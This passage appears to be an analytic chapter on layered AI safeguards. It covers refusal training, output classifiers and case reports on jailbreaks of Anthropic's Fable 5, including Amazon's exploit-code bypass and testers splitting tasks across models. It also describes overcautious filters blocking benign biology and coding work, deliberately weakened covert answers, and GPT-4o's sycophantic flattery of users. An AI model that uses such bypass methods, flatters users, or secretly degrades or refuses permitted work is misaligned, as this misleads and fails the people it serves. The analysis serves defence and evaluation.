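A filter that misses half of the attacks that beat the model only doubles the attacker's work, while one that misses 5% multiplies it by about 20.

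The figure varies widely for a single filter in the results from Cao and colleagues. gpt-oss-safeguard let through about 1% of the harmful answers that the original model would have given with DeepInception, but 44% with PAIR and 49% with PAP. An attacker who tries all three will stop using DeepInception, so the filter's average over the three methods overstates how well it would work against him.

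Two layers are more likely to fail together if they learned from the same examples or judge the same text. A filter trained on the jailbreaks also used for refusal training may miss the same attacks as the model. A classifier that reads the answer has a better chance of catching what the model missed, because the answer may not contain the disguise that got the request past the model. A classifier for one subject can also have a much lower threshold for blocking than the model has for refusing, since a developer can tolerate more false positives on a narrow range of requests.

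The attacker's effort also depends on whether he can tell which layer stopped him. Suppose one wording in 10 gets past the model and, independently, one change in 20 gets past the filter. If he learns only that an attempt failed, he needs 200 attempts on average to find a combination that works. If he can see which layer blocked him, he can solve the two problems separately, as long as solving one does not undo the other. That takes about 10 attempts for the model and 20 for the filter, or 30 in all.

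Anthropic's responses include a field that names the classifier that fired. An attacker can learn from this field, but honest developers need it to find out why their programs stopped working. A provider could hide it from new accounts and show it to customers it has reason to trust, which would slow an attacker down without leaving every developer to guess.

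## Case reports from deployed AI models, 2025 and 2026

In June 2026 a hacker claimed to have beaten the safeguards on Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic replied that the hacker had got past only the model's trained refusals, and that the classifiers had still worked. Case reports like this one include dates and side effects that controlled tests lack, but they cannot be used to calculate success rates because nobody knows how many people tried and failed. They also omit attacks that nobody noticed, and most of their details come from the company under attack.

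### One model in two forms

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new class of models, to a limited group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 9, Anthropic announced that its safeguards were strong enough for a general release, and launched Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for vetted users. In the month before the launch, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards.

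Training alone could not easily have produced this pair, which differ only in their safeguards. A model trained to refuse exploit work would refuse the defenders as well. Anthropic could have trained a second model for them, but it would have had to test and run both. It could have trained one model to help anyone who claims to be a defender, but attackers would soon make the same claim. With a filter, the company only has to check who owns an account and switch off the right classifiers.

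This flexibility matters more when there are several dangerous subjects. Fable 5 launched with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for *distillation* (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Anthropic also planned a version for approved biologists, with the biology classifiers off and the cybersecurity ones on. Switching three classifiers on or off gives eight versions of one model, which would otherwise require training eight separate models. OpenAI's switchable refusal boundary and Roland and colleagues' removable modules offer some of the same flexibility, but a developer has to build them in during training.

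### The launch figures

Anthropic's earlier biology classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. The company widened them for Fable 5, partly because of a test on viruses used in gene therapy. Without being trained for the task, Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Someone designing a dangerous virus could use the same ability without mentioning a weapon.

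Anthropic reported that Fable 5 fell back to the weaker model in less than 5% of sessions, while Cunningham and colleagues' weapons classifier flagged 0.05% of queries. These rates aren't directly comparable because a session contains many queries. If each session contained 20 queries, each with the same independent chance of a flag, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of queries. On these assumptions, Fable 5's broad classifiers flagged queries at up to about five times the rate of the narrow weapons classifier.

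The average understates the burden on people who work in a blocked field, because flags are spread unevenly across users. At launch, a biologist might have seen a fallback on almost every question and a novelist none.

An outside bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the successes in Anthropic's February 2025 challenge came only near the end of about 3,700 hours of attempts. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 during a brief first test. Another tester got no harmful answers to single requests about cyberattacks, even with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, but nobody had designed those jailbreaks to beat Fable 5's classifiers.

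### A safeguard that users could not see

Users of Fable 5 received notice of its fallbacks, with one exception. According to the model's system card, as reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), people who asked for help with cutting-edge AI development would get deliberately weakened answers without being told.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the original passage, which named three methods Anthropic might use: changing the user's prompt, pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction, or adding a small set of specially trained weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The safeguard was partly a filter, because a detector picked out the requests, and partly a training-time control, because two of the three methods changed how the model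 itself worked while it answered.

The defensive argument for secrecy is the same one that led Facebook to hide its response to phishing. But an honest researcher could mistake a deliberately poor answer for the model's best work and build on it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage", and researchers who usually agree with Anthropic about safety also objected.

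Anthropic apologised the day after launch and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like requests on other restricted subjects. Anthropic notes in its revised system card of June 11 that a previous version described the safeguard's initial form. The company could reverse the policy quickly because it only had to change what happened after a request was flagged.

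### Two reported bypasses

A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have beaten Fable 5, reported using several AI agents to get useful answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and published screenshots. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, which works on nearly all language models but does not disable the separate classifiers.

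The security writer Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. If it means getting any answer the model was trained to refuse, Pliny probably succeeded, and Anthropic nearly concedes this in its reply. If a jailbreak has to provide real help with an attack, the dispute is about how useful the answers were, and screenshots are weak evidence of that. Psychological manipulation did not trigger a fallback, so Pliny may have faced little more than trained refusals on that subject. Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got dangerous material past its safeguards, but such a review can find only misuse that the company knows how to recognise.

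Amazon researchers found a bypass that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and on June 12 barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all releases of leading models.

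Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Every model tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these tests are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, but it still got past a filter that Anthropic had meant to block such requests.

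Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. According to Anthropic, government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The 99% figure applies to one technique that Anthropic had just spent two weeks studying. As with retrained spam filters, success against a known attack is weak evidence of success against new variations. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase.

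### The safety margin in practice

Anthropic called the Amazon bypass minor because, in its view, it had reached only into Fable 5's safety margin. Suppose, for example, that a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, harmful requests score at least 80, and the developer blocks everything above 40 to leave a safety margin. A disguise that lowers a score by 25 lets through requests that would have scored up to 65, none of them harmful. An attacker would have to lower a harmful request's score by at least 40 to get it through.

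This is the wider gap from Dalvi and colleagues' spam game, and it has the same drawback. Harmless requests that score between 40 and 80 are blocked or get a weaker answer. The wider gap also offers little protection against a universal jailbreak, which can lower the scores of the most harmful requests far enough to pass.

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers were supposed to block. *Dual-use* work is useful to both attackers and defenders.

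| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

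Most of what Amazon found fits the low-risk row. The code that demonstrated an exploit is harder to place there, because exploit development is in the high-risk row. Anthropic's argument that the whole bypass was minor therefore depends on its finding that weaker models could write the same code.

These classifiers cover fraud and scams only when malware or something similar is involved, so the kind of misuse most like spam is left largely to other safeguards.

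### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute with the government also led Anthropic to propose a common way of rating jailbreaks. Its draft scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools he already has?
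- **Breadth:** How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- **Ease of weaponization:** How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** How easily could an attacker obtain it?

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

The rating therefore depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been rated severe, but the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

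Amazon's bypass would also rate CJS-0 if weaker models could do everything it unlocked. That rating is relevant to a government deciding whether to withdraw a model, but it is less useful for judging a filter, because a weakness that exposes only harmless abilities in one model might expose dangerous ones in a more capable successor. Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it proposed the scale just after losing the use of its own product over such a finding. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to develop the scale, which may make the final version less favourable to any one company.

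### Loosening the filters

Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier on August 7, 59 days after launch. Before retraining it, the company asked internal and external experts to comment on the new rules. Fable 5 could then answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. It still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

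The new classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, so for every 1,000 requests the old one sent to the weaker model, the new one would send about 150. If the other 850 were all harmless, the change helped users a lot without helping attackers. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and risky research. But it published no rate of missed harmful requests for either version, so outsiders cannot tell how much the change weakened protection.

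The cybersecurity classifiers changed on September 1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that the new model's cybersecurity safeguards would intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Part of the drop came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, though not to write exploits for them, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the classifiers became more accurate.

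In June the government suspended two models after Amazon got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities. Less than three months later, Fable 5.1 would look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user who asked.

The safeguards also produced false positives on work with no obvious connection to hacking or biology. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5 scored zero on every task where its safeguards intervened. It scored 17.1% overall, below Opus 5's 26.9%, though Opus 5 is normally less capable. Anthropic thought the safeguards had probably lowered Fable 5's results, but did not say by how much.

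### Testing the looser filter

Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for known flaws. The testers found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

They did partly succeed by dividing the work, as Glukhov and colleagues had predicted. In ten sessions, they split a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without showing the model the whole objective. Four of the ten sessions produced a working exploit, but only after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. The classifiers blocked requests that stated the objective openly.

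These attacks took a lot of manual work, and each was specific to its task. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced similar results without help from Fable 5.1. That is plausible for well-known flaws, since public material describes them. The attacks would be more concerning if the same approach worked on a flaw that only the strongest models could exploit.

Another company, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker that asked 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

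The model's trained behaviour had meanwhile become slightly less safe. Without the production classifiers or any standing instructions, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.7% of harmful single requests, compared with 96.9% for Fable 5, although Anthropic's grading was deliberately strict. Adding the instructions from Anthropic's own chat product raised both models to about 99.5%. With those instructions, Fable 5.1 also refused 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, up from none without them.

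A new version of a model can lose some of its trained safety even when its developer tries to preserve it. A few paragraphs of instructions may restore most of it, but software companies that use the model directly have to write those instructions themselves.

### An OpenAI update that flattered its users

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn a training update, although no attacker was involved. On April 24, 2025, it began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

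OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traced the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI checked the update much as Bursztein had advised email providers to check new filters, and it passed. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good.

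OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, taking about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

OpenAI removed the flattery by restoring the old version of the model, but this did not repair the new version. On May 2, the company was still working out what had happened. For a lasting fix, it planned to refine its training methods, add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when the evidence was hard to quantify.

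The case is also relevant to preference poisoning, because honest users' ratings alone may have helped change the behaviour of a model that hundreds of millions of people used.

### How long repairs took

The table puts these cases beside the gap in refusal training that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

| Problem | Response | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden limits on AI development work | Anthropic announced a visible fallback | 1 day after launch |
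| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | OpenAI changed the standing instructions | About 3 days after the release began |
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | OpenAI restored the old model | About 5 days after the release began |
| Missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI supplied a corrected model | Within 7 days of the report |
| Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 | Anthropic retrained a classifier | Within 18 days of the export controls |
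| Too many biology fallbacks on Fable 5 | Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained a classifier | 59 days after launch |

The three fastest responses involved no retraining. Developers can make such quick changes with either kind of control, since they can restore an old model or an old classifier.

Among the slower repairs, OpenAI corrected its model's refusals faster than Anthropic retrained either classifier. This is only weak evidence that refusal training is quicker to fix, because the tasks were very different. OpenAI had to close one narrow gap in an unreleased model. Anthropic had to satisfy the government in one case and reconsider what to block across a whole science in the other. The cases do suggest that retraining takes only a small part of the time needed to replace a classifier, since the developer also has to decide what to block, collect examples and test for new mistakes.

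### Misuse that other safeguards missed

All of these repairs began after someone noticed a problem. To find misuse that nobody reports, Anthropic began asking its models to judge conversations they had just had (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, 2026). After each answer, the system adds a short instruction, and the model states whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it was and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little computing power because the model has already processed the conversation.

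On Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. If a service had 10 million conversations a day, nearly all of them harmless, that rate would produce about 100,000 false flags daily. That is far too many for automatic bans, but self-assessment could work as a first screen, with the most urgent cases going to reviewers.

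Reviewing conversations afterwards can also conflict with customers' privacy. At launch, Anthropic required all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be stored for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Customers objected. By September, Anthropic was letting eligible businesses use Fable 5.1 without having their traffic stored, while it prepared a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud.

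Zhang and colleagues report that, since June, self-assessment had revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. The 78% measures the model's agreement with another classifier, so it does not show how much misuse remains hidden. A harmful conversation that both overlook does not count as a miss.
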